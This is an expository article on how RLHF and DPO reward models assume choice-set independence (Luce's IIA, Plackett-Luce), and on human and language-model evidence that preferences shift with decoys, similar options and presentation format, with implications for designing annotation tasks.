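# Learning preferences from rankings when the choice depends on the alternatives shown

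## What a reward model assumes about a ranking

Preference learning trains AI systems on comparative judgements. A person reads a prompt and two or more candidate responses, then picks the best or ranks them, and a training procedure uses many such judgements to infer a measure of what people like. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can specify in advance but most people recognise when they see them, such as tact or a sensible length. The statistical models behind it come from psychology and economics and are decades older than language models. They assume that each response has a fixed score and that the odds of choosing one response over another depend only on their two scores, so showing a third response doesn't change those odds.

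A choice set is the group of alternatives that a person sees together when choosing or ranking. People's relative preference between two alternatives often changes when the other alternatives in the set change, which is called choice-set dependence. Its effect on a trained system depends on where training uses the reward model's fixed scores and on which patterns of choice those scores rule out.

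### From judgements to a policy

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Post-training also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while RLHF mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

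*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of four produced six pairs and a ranking of nine produced thirty-six.

A reward model is typically a language model whose output layer produces a single number instead of a next word. Write $r(x,y)$ for the number it gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model turns two such scores into a probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

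$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal its score minus the other's score. Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 1 means that about 73% of judgements go to the higher-scoring response. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the data. A pair's loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the chosen response a 90% chance of being preferred, and 2.3 if it gave 10%. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. The InstructGPT researchers fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until responses written by the contractors averaged zero.

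The last step tunes the policy, which is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this step:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

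The KL term measures how much the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. The exact solution that maximises this expression is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran that solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy:

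$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is far too expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains depends only on how far training has moved the probabilities of the two responses. Write $\rho(y)$ for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's probability of it. With $y_w$ as the chosen response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the loss is:

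$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on this loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Like RLHF, it assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, but the reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities.

### A ranking as a string of choices

Bradley-Terry covers two responses. For one choice from a larger set $S$, the multinomial logit makes each response's probability proportional to the exponential of its score (dropping the prompt from the notation):

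$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(y')}}$$

With two responses in $S$ this is Bradley-Terry again. A full ranking needs one more idea, which is to treat it as a sequence of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the whole set, sets it aside, picks the best of what is left, and goes on until one remains. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, describe this as picking "from a shrinking slate of options". Applying the multinomial logit at every round gives the Plackett-Luce model:

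$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

Suppose three responses A, B and C have exponentiated scores of 3, 2 and 1. The probability of choosing A from all three is 3/6, and the probability of then choosing B from the remaining two is 2/3. The last choice always has probability 1 because only one response is left. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

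That multiplication assumes that each round is independent of the others once the set of remaining responses is known, and that each response keeps the same score in every round, so removing A has no effect on how B compares with C. Plackett-Luce also assumes that annotators rank from the top, choosing the best response first and then the best of those left. An annotator might instead discard the worst response first, then the next worst. Seshadri and colleagues point out that the same choice model, run as repeated elimination, generally produces a different family of ranking distributions.

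Rafailov and colleagues derive a Plackett-Luce version of DPO by the same cancellation. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) also uses Plackett-Luce, to train a reward model for a simulated agent from rankings of segments of the agent's behaviour, with a vision-language model as the judge. InstructGPT instead splits each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four becomes six two-way comparisons. Plackett-Luce treats the same ranking as one choice from four, one from three and one from two.

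### Luce's IIA

Take any two responses $a$ and $b$ in a choice set $S$ and divide one logit probability by the other. The denominators are the same sum, so they cancel:

$$\frac{P(a \mid S)}{P(b \mid S)} = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(b)}} = e^{r(a) - r(b)}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $S$, so the ratio of the two choice probabilities is the same in every choice set that contains both items. This property is called Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (Luce's IIA), after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

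In Luce's own 1959 formulation, the probability of choosing $a$ from a large set equals the probability that the choice falls in a smaller subset containing $a$, times the probability of choosing $a$ when only that subset is on offer. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives the equivalence between this axiom and constant odds. It also gives Luce's theorem that, when every probability is positive, choices obey the axiom if and only if they follow a multinomial logit for some set of scores. The score $r(a)$ can be the logarithm of the probability of choosing $a$ from the full set of items, and the axiom then yields the logit formula for every smaller set.

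Luce's IIA is equivalent to the logit model, so no set of scores lets a logit exactly describe a dataset that violates it. The same holds for rankings built by repeated choice. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) observes that any choice model satisfying IIA produces a Plackett-Luce distribution when it is applied repeatedly to the remaining alternatives.

### Dog, cat and feline

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three one-word guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose people are as likely to prefer dogs as cats, and all three responses have the same score. When the choice is between "dog" and "cat", the logit gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding "feline" lowers the probability of "dog" to 1/3, even though "feline" is only a synonym for "cat".

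If we replace the logit with an actual population, half dog lovers and half cat lovers who don't care which word for cat they get, the choice between "dog" and "cat" still splits evenly. When all three words are offered, the dog lovers still choose "dog" and the cat lovers split between the two words for cat, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The odds of "dog" against "cat" have changed from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates Luce's IIA.

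Economists tell an older version of this example, in which a traveller chooses between a car, a red bus and a blue bus. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) credits it to Gérard Debreu in 1960, though Debreu's own version had a Debussy quartet and two performances of the same Beethoven symphony. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) removes a bus instead of adding one. Its traveller takes the car half the time and each of two identical buses a quarter of the time. Without the blue bus, a logit model fitted to those figures predicts that she drives two-thirds of the time, but the sensible prediction is that she takes the red bus whenever she would have taken the blue one.

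Later work calls responses like "cat" and "feline" approximate clones, meaning they are so similar that people are nearly indifferent between them. Clones are more common in text than in the bus example, because almost any text has close paraphrases and a language model asked the same question several times will often produce some. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that human preferences over text do not satisfy IIA. They argue from examples rather than from measurements of people, but it is hard to see how the conclusion could be false in general when answers are so easy to reword.

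Nobody in the pet example changes their mind; every dog lover prefers "dog" in both choice sets. The shift appears only when different people's choices are pooled, as they are in preference datasets. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Some of the remaining disagreement will be carelessness and some will be differences in taste, which are enough to cause the same shift when the alternatives include clones.

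### Random utility and regularity

In a random utility model, each chooser draws a score for every item, independently of the set shown, and picks the item with the highest score. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) writes the score as the sum of a part the analyst can observe and a random part. It gives Daniel McFadden's 1974 result that if the random parts are independent across items and all follow the same bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the multinomial logit.

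The assumption of independence across items fails for synonyms. It gives "cat" and "feline" separate random terms, so the same person could score one high and the other low. In the half-and-half population, the scores of the two words rise and fall together from person to person. This population still fits a random utility model, because each person's scores don't depend on the choice set, but it doesn't fit a logit.

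All random utility models have a weaker property called regularity, which means that adding an alternative never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. If an existing item has the highest score in the larger set, it also has the highest score in the smaller set, so everyone who would choose it from the larger set would also choose it from the smaller one. Regularity still holds if ties are broken at random. In the pet example, "dog" stays at 1/2 and "cat" falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so regularity holds even though Luce's IIA does not.

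A mixed population with stable tastes can violate Luce's IIA but not regularity. So if adding a response makes an existing one more popular, as happens with some decoys (alternatives that few people choose but that shift choices between the others), the set of responses shown has affected how people judge.

### Arrow's IIA and transitivity

Kenneth Arrow's IIA is a different condition from Luce's, despite the shared name. It applies to rules that combine individuals' rankings into one group ranking, and it requires the group's ordering of two items to depend only on how the individuals order those two.

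It can fail with only five annotators. Three of them rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Each response is scored by its Borda count, meaning its average rate of winning against the others. A beats B for three of the five annotators and beats C for three, which averages 0.6. B beats A for two and beats C for all five, which averages 0.7, so the group places B above A. The two annotators then change their ranking to B, A, C. Nobody has changed their view of A against B, but A's count rises to 0.8 while B's stays at 0.7, so the group now places A above B. The choice set was the same throughout, so this example does not involve Luce's IIA.

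*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), crediting Siththaranjan and colleagues, notes that the best Bradley-Terry fit in RLHF ranks responses by their Borda counts. In the example, this means a fit in which annotators compare every pair equally often. The fitted model satisfies Luce's IIA by construction, but it can violate Arrow's because it ranks by Borda count. Papers can therefore correctly report either that RLHF assumes IIA or that RLHF violates it, depending on which condition they mean.

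Some of the confusion goes back to Luce, who presented the choice axiom as a probabilistic relative of Arrow's principle. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) makes that link precise, but for yet another version of Arrow's principle, which concerns the consistency of one person's choices across different sets. Arrow's condition on groups also has to be adapted before it applies to RLHF. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) stress that voters in the classical setting rank a fixed, finite list of candidates, whereas each annotator sees only a few of an unlimited number of possible responses, and the reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen.

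Transitivity is a third condition: if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting on each pair satisfies Arrow's IIA because it uses only the annotators' preferences over that pair, but it still produces a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, although the actual split is two to one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that one person's preferences can also form a cycle when different attributes dominate different comparisons. In the pet example, every pair is an exact tie, so there is no cycle,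 but Luce's IIA still fails.

### Why pairwise data can look harmless

Most preference data for language models consists of pairs, and Xu and colleagues describe the flaw as "not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs in the usual way. Suppose people in their example choose between "dog" and "cat", then "dog" and "feline", then "cat" and "feline". The logit with equal scores predicts an even split each time. The half-and-half population would also split evenly, provided that dog lovers choose at random between "cat" and "feline". A pairwise dataset of any size would therefore fit both explanations equally well. The two differ only when people see all three responses together, and logit fits can go visibly wrong on such larger sets.

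Luce's IIA requires the odds between two alternatives to stay the same across choice sets. Pairwise data show each pair in only one choice set, the pair itself, so they can't be used to test IIA. The logit still requires pairwise choices to satisfy a condition that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call Luce's Product Rule. Under this rule, odds multiply along a chain: if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 4 to 1. Testing the rule takes at least three responses to the same prompt, with every pair among them compared. If each prompt comes with a single pair, the rule can't be tested either, because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some difference of scores.

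A good fit to pairwise comparisons is weak evidence that a response's score doesn't depend on the alternatives shown. Even when there are only two responses, annotators see each in the context of the other. A two-sentence answer may seem curt next to a careful page-long answer but direct next to a rambling one. If annotators judge this way, their labels reflect the pairing as well as the answer, and the reward model has to combine both in a single score. Reinforcement learning then applies that scoring to new responses that no annotator has compared with the original competitor.

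Splitting a longer ranking into pairs leaves out more of the context. When an InstructGPT contractor ranked nine responses, the ranking yielded thirty-six pairs. The contractor judged each pair with the other seven responses in view, but the loss for that pair includes only the two responses in it.

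## How preferences change with the alternatives shown

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied choice-set dependence since the 1970s, mostly with products, gambles and simple shapes. A typical experiment offers one group two options and another group the same two plus a third, then compares how each group divides between the original pair. A few patterns recur, and they have different causes. In the pet example, the odds of choosing one option over the other change even though everyone's tastes stay fixed. In other cases, the other options shown change which of the two a person prefers.

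### Similar options

A new option usually takes more choices from an option it resembles than from a dissimilar one. Amos Tversky demonstrated this similarity effect in 1972 and explained it with a model called elimination by aspects. In this model, a person picks a desirable feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked. The person then discards every option that lacks that feature and repeats these steps until one option is left.

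Suppose a reader is choosing between a short answer and a detailed one. Half the time the reader thinks of brevity first, and half the time detail, so each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If a second detailed answer is added, the reader still picks the short one whenever brevity comes first, and the two detailed answers split the remaining cases, so the probabilities become 50%, 25% and 25%. The population of dog and cat lovers produced the same figures, but here they come from one person whose priorities vary from one occasion to the next.

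Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context* (1992), found a comparable loss with personal computers. When students chose between a 640K machine for $1,000 and a 720K machine for $1,225, 41% took the 720K machine. Another group could also choose an 840K machine for $1,400. Among those who still took one of the original two, only 26% took the 720K machine. Simonson and Tversky attribute the loss mainly to how the new machine changes the apparent price of memory, but say similarity may contribute.

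### Decoys and compromises

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that a new option can also increase choices of the option it resembles. They added a decoy that was clearly worse than one option, the target, but not clearly worse than the other. This made the target more popular, which researchers call the attraction effect. In Simonson and Tversky's version with microwave ovens, 43% of people chose a Panasonic over a cheaper Emerson when both were 35% off. When the choices also included a larger Panasonic at only 10% off, 13% chose it and 60% chose the smaller Panasonic.

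*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) illustrates one explanation, which is that people compare options two at a time and count wins. If the target and the competitor are equally good, neither wins their comparison. The target clearly beats the decoy, but the competitor and the decoy are hard to rank, so the target gets one win and the competitor gets none.

In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson reported in 1989, an option becomes more popular when a new alternative makes it the middle one, even if the new alternative is not inferior. Simonson and Tversky found that people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 camera. When a $470 model was also on offer, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the dearest. The odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheapest rose from 1:1 to about 2.6:1. Simonson and Tversky suggest that people weigh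 disadvantages more heavily than advantages of the same size. This favours the middle option because it has only small disadvantages against either extreme, while each extreme has a large disadvantage against the other.

In Simonson's 1989 experiment with calculator batteries, a third option shifted people's choices even though nobody could choose it. All the participants chose between the same two batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and the other 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the page listed only these two, 57% took the 12-hour battery. That rose to 66% when the page also listed an out-of-stock 10-hour battery with no risk, and fell to 40% when it listed an out-of-stock 16-hour battery with a 6% risk. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) describes a similar effect with decoys, called the "phantom" attraction effect, in which people can see the inferior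 option but can't choose it.

### Mixed tastes and changed preferences

Similarity effects can come from people whose tastes never change. Attraction can't, if it is strong enough to raise the target's share, because that breaks regularity. The proof that every random utility model obeys regularity takes two lines. For an option $a$ in a set $S$ and a new option $b$, leaving ties aside:

$$\{a \text{ scores highest in } S \cup \{b\}\} \subseteq \{a \text{ scores highest in } S\}$$

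$$\text{so} \quad P(a \mid S \cup \{b\}) \le P(a \mid S)$$

The proof covers every mixture of fixed tastes, because a mixture is a random utility model in which the randomness comes from who is choosing. No such mixture can therefore explain the Panasonic's rise from 43% to 60%, unless the rise was due to chance. With 60 people in each group, the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

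*A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) shows that mixtures can produce the similarity and compromise effects, but not the attraction effect or its opposite, the repulsion effect. In the repulsion effect, an inferior option makes people less likely to choose the option it resembles. For example, when people choose between candy and an orange, adding a spoiled clementine makes the candy more popular.

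However, a mixture of fixed tastes can reproduce the compromise effect only if those tastes are rather odd. When the $470 camera appeared, the cheapest camera's share fell by 28 points and the middle camera's didn't fall at all. If tastes were fixed, the people who bought the most expensive camera would be those who preferred the cheapest to the middle one. Simonson and Tversky show that under plausible conditions, fixed tastes would instead make the middle option lose proportionally more than the cheapest. The middle camera's rise from 50% to 57% would break regularity, but with just over a hundred people in each group, it could be chance. The batteries are a cleaner case because everyone had the same two options to choose from, so fixed tastes predict the same split in every group.

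If annotators merely have different tastes, as in the pet example, recording who chose what could help to separate them. But if preferences change with the set, even a single annotator's label depends partly on the other responses shown, whether or not that counts as a mistake. Finding no violation of regularity is only weak evidence that preferences haven't changed, because one group's switch from A to B can hide another's switch from B to A.

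### Earlier items and items judged alone

Preferences also depend on what people saw before the current choice. Simonson and Tversky had students choose among gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact disks, and one participant received their chosen gift. In the first choices, an extra coupon cost some students $5 in cash and others $15. Everyone then made the same two choices, in which a coupon cost $10. After the cheap coupons, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% after the expensive ones. This is a contrast effect, in which $10 seems expensive after $5 and cheap after $15. The earlier prices carried no information about what a coupon was worth to the student.

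Ratings of AI agents show the same effect. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, recruited 900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for six experiments. Each worker watched an agent play an Atari game, rated it from 1 to 5, then watched and rated a moderately skilled agent playing the same game. The first agent was weak, moderate or strong, depending on the group to which the worker was randomly assigned. After attention checks, the groups being compared had between 31 and 41 members each.

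In all three games tested, workers rated the moderate agent higher after a weak one and lower after a strong one than the control group did. Based on the reported rank statistics, a random rating from a group that saw a weak or strong agent first would differ from a random control-group rating in the expected direction 63% to 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was not statistically significant for an agent recorded late in training, which viewers could hardly tell from the strong one.

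Ramesh and colleagues also report that contrast effects can cut an agent's performance by up to 98%, but this figure comes from simulated raters. In the worst cases, the simulation shrank the reward every time the agent set a new high score, and average scores in the game Breakout fell from 24.2 to between 0.3 and 4.4. When the reward shrank only once, halfway through training, and by a gentler rule, the score rose to 40.9. The human experiments show that raters are biased in this direction, but not how quickly real raters' standards rise over a long training run.

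Judging items one at a time removes decoys, but it can change the ranking in another way. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the intact dictionary or $20 for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a flaw. Text probably has attributes of both kinds. A reader can notice a rude tone in a single response, but may not realise that the response omits something important until another response includes it.

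### Two controlled experiments

Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, looked for these effects by asking students to pick the largest of three rectangles, a task in which taste plays no part. Two of the rectangles had the same area but different shapes. The third was a decoy, similar to one of them but slightly smaller. Fifty-three students each completed 720 trials, and the researchers analysed the 49 who passed an accuracy check. With the most effective type of decoy, students chose one of the two equal rectangles 56% of the time when the decoy resembled it and 45% of the time when the decoy resembled the other.

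The 11-point gap is too wide for a random utility model, although the experiment doesn't test regularity directly because it had no condition with only two rectangles. Under such a model, adding a decoy can't raise a rectangle's share or lower it by more than the decoy's own share. The decoys received 3% and 4% of choices, so the model allows a gap of at most 4 points. About 69% of participants showed the effect. In a separate group of 62 students, 69% showed a similarity effect. Among 59 others, 66% showed the compromise effect, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

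Most experiments test a few hand-picked decoys. *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice* (Dumbalska, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead varied the decoy across the whole range of price and quality. Its 233 online participants first guessed the monthly rents of 500 houses from photographs. They then ranked sets of three houses by value for money and earned bonuses for rankings consistent with their guesses. Two houses in each set offered equal value by the participant's own estimates, but one was better and more expensive than the other. The third, the decoy, could fall anywhere on a ten-by-ten grid of price and quality.

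The researchers kept the 189 participants who were clearly not answering at random. Attraction and compromise decoys shifted the relative preference between the two main houses by about 3 to 5%. The researchers also found a repulsion effect when the third house was better than one of the two, but no significant similarity effect. People who showed a stronger attraction effect also tended to show a stronger compromise effect (a correlation of 0.72) and a weaker similarity effect (−0.46). A single factor accounted for about 95% of the variation in the map.

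Dumbalska and colleagues explain the map with a model in which people judge each attribute relative to the average of the set. For an attribute $i$ of option $A$, such as quality, the subjective value is

$$u_i(A) = \sigma\left(\frac{v_i(A) - \bar v_i - c_i}{s}\right)$$

where $v_i(A)$ is the attribute's ordinary value, $\bar v_i$ is its average over the three options, and $c_i$ and $s$ shift and stretch the S-shaped curve $\sigma$. Suppose the third house is cheap and shabby, a slightly worse version of the modest one. It pulls the average quality down, so both main houses look better on quality than before. The modest house gains more, because the better one is already near the flat top of the curve. No house has a fixed score in this model, since changing any of the three changes the average against which people judge the others.

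### The dispute over attraction

Most early demonstrations of attraction described each product by two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 experiments with things people could see, taste or recognise, including fruit, soft drinks, photographs of hotel rooms and films. Sample sizes ranged from 68 to 681. None of the experiments showed attraction, and the target's share fell in 14. Volvic spring water's share fell from 70% to 52% when the researchers added a brand called Duck Fart.

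The researchers then changed only how they presented the options. In two experiments with gambles, people chose between a safe bet and a risky bet, with or without a decoy slightly worse than the risky one.

| Participants | How people saw the chance of winning | Risky bet's share without decoy | Risky bet's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 507 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| 507 | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
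| 791 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| 791 | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy had a large effect when people read the probability as a number and almost none when they saw it as the shaded part of a wheel. An earlier study had found an attraction effect with products that had both a numerical quality rating and a verbal description. Frederick and colleagues reproduced that result, but the effect disappeared when they removed the rating and kept the description. They also failed to reproduce five published effects with less artificial materials, including the rectangle result and two of Simonson and Tversky's.

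Yang and Lynn also reported weak or inconsistent effects in 2014. Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that the attraction effect may fail if people already strongly prefer one of the main options, can't easily see that the decoy is worse, differ widely in how they weigh the attributes, or particularly like or dislike the decoy. Some of the natural experiments probably had these problems. The reply is harder to apply to a 2021 study by Trendl and colleagues, who avoided all of these problems using real films and still found an effect of almost exactly zero.

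Layout and decision time also change context effects, according to a 2021 review by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*. People show attraction and compromise effects when each option has its own row in a table. When each option has its own column instead, attraction becomes weak and compromise reverses. Attraction and compromise also grow when people have more time to decide, while similarity effects appear even when people have only a quarter of a second. The reversal suggests that a developer can't assume the direction of these effects in a new annotation interface.

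*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* offers a partial explanation of the failures. Its experiments, published in December 2025, test whether the decoy compares worse with the target than with the competitor. With rectangles, it often doesn't. If the target and the competitor both have an area of 50 and the decoy has an area of 40, the decoy is smaller than both by the same amount, so it gives the target no special advantage. The researchers designed star shapes that made the decoy much more clearly inferior to the target than to the competitor. The stars produced an attraction effect in a triangular layout, where earlier work had found the effect reversed, while rectangles in the same layout produced no overall effect.

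The attraction effect therefore seems real but dependent on a clear, one-sided comparison. Two responses to a prompt rarely differ on two numerical scales, so the large effects found with numerical gambles are a poor guide to text. Sets of language model responses may still contain clear decoys, such as a near-copy of one response with an obvious error added. The copy is plainly worse than the original but may be hard to rank against a response in a different style.

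### People comparing text

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people's preference between two AI-written responses changes when the third response shown with them changes. The closest human evidence comes from judgements of search results.

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers to rank three documents by their relevance to a topic. One document was relevant and another was not. The third was either a decoy, which resembled the irrelevant document but was less relevant, or an unrelated document. Workers ranked the irrelevant document first 12% of the time when the third document was unrelated and 35% of the time when it was a decoy. That is a large shift for real text, and ranking three documents is close to what InstructGPT's contractors did. But unlike many preferences between chatbot responses, relevance to a topic has an expert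 answer. Also, an algorithm chose the decoys by word matching and similarity, so some may not have looked worse to a reader than the irrelevant document.

Eickhoff also compared this ranking task with ordinary yes-or-no judgements, counting only the top-ranked document as relevant. The ranking labels agreed with experts 71% of the time and the yes-or-no labels 79%. Some of that gap may come from the change in format rather than the decoy. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) reports that users who know less about a topic tend to give higher usefulness ratings to the document that a decoy favours.

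Research on RLHF annotators has examined other kinds of instability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preference for the opposite one. Both results make it plausible that annotators form some preferences on the spot, in which case the other responses shown could influence them. Neither study varied those responses.

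### Language models' own choices

Language models now supply many of the labels that people used to provide, so the models' own choice-set dependence can enter the training data. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the 1982 decoy experiment to language models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates and found that adding a candidate clearly inferior to one of the others raised that other candidate's chances. Compromise effects were strong in GPT-4 and weaker in GPT-3.5. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects across several GPT models, although the pattern across decoys differed somewhat from the human one.

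In the most detailed test so far, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial decision model that doesn't generate text but takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They gave it classification tasks, such as identifying what a bank customer wants, and measured the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival before and after adding a third label. In the main datasets, the odds typically shifted by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 in either direction, more than the random variation between identical requests. Even adding a label from an unrelated subject shifted the odds, though that label received at most 0.1% of the probability.

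An added label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which is a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect. When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct label's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. Under Luce's IIA it would have fallen to about 49%. The paraphrase received 12.4% and the original wording kept 23.6%, whereas elimination by aspects predicts an even split. Jev therefore treated the two wordings as partial substitutes. With 255 options in the list, the typical shift grew to a factor of about 2.8.

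Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on Kev-4B, a model that scores each option independently and then converts the scores into probabilities, much as a reward model with a multinomial logit would. Its odds barely changed when they added an option. But adding the paraphrase lowered the probability of the correct label, as adding "feline" lowers the probability of "dog" in the logit model. This error resulted from the stable odds that independent scoring guarantees.

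Those experiments changed only the options shown, by adding one. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, always offered a standard and a premium version of a product and varied the surrounding text. All 12 models chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade than when it suggested a routine purchase, and on average the rate more than doubled. Suggestions attached to earlier items in the prompt also affected a later, neutral choice, so asking a model to judge several items in one prompt may bias its later judgments. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce these effects.

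One theory holds that people's choices shift when they buy a treat because they care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues also tested whether models' choices shift for the same reason. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. Models can thus make choices similar to people's while weighing the options' attributes differently, so an experiment on AI judges is a weak substitute for one on human annotators.

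Judging options separately doesn't reliably help models either. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each option instead of showing it a list to choose from, the choice-set dependence almost vanished, but the model picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) reports that a language model judging pairs of outputs in adversarial examples did better with separate ratings. It scored about 52 when it rated outputs one at a time, 36 when it compared them directly, and 40 when it compared them with step-by-step reasoning. The results may differ because a list of possible labels helps a classifier tell close categories apart, while a direct comparison can draw a judge's attention to superficial differences between two outputs.

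## Choosing what annotators see and how they answer

Before collecting any labels, a developer decides how many responses each annotator sees, where those responses come from, what question to ask about them and what to store with the answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "ballot design", a term borrowed from elections. These decisions determine how much the data costs and how much the other responses shown can influence a label.

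### Pairs, rankings and ratings

A developer with seven responses to one prompt can ask annotators to score each response separately, compare every pair, pick the best or rank all seven.

| Format | Answers needed | Pairs put in order | What the annotator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 7 scores | Up to 21, fewer with ties | One response at a time |
| Every pair | 21 choices | 21 | Two responses at a time |
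| Best of seven | 1 choice | 6 | All seven |
| Full ranking | 1 ranking | 21 | All seven |

An annotator who ranks seven responses orders all 21 pairs after reading only those seven, while judging each pair separately means reading 42. But in a ranking, the annotator judges each pair with five other responses in view, any of which could act as a decoy or make one of the two look like a compromise. Picking only the best of seven is quicker still, but it leaves the other six unordered, and a logit fitted to such choices can underrate responses that have close copies in the set.

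Separate ratings let annotators judge each candidate without seeing the others. Context still affects the ratings, because annotators' standards drift with what they rated earlier, as happened with the people who watched Atari agents. Annotators also use scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 7.

OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time for InstructGPT to speed up data collection. The contractors first scored each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all, and the instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The researchers then split the rankings into pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a ranking together in one training step, which also let the model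 process each response only once.

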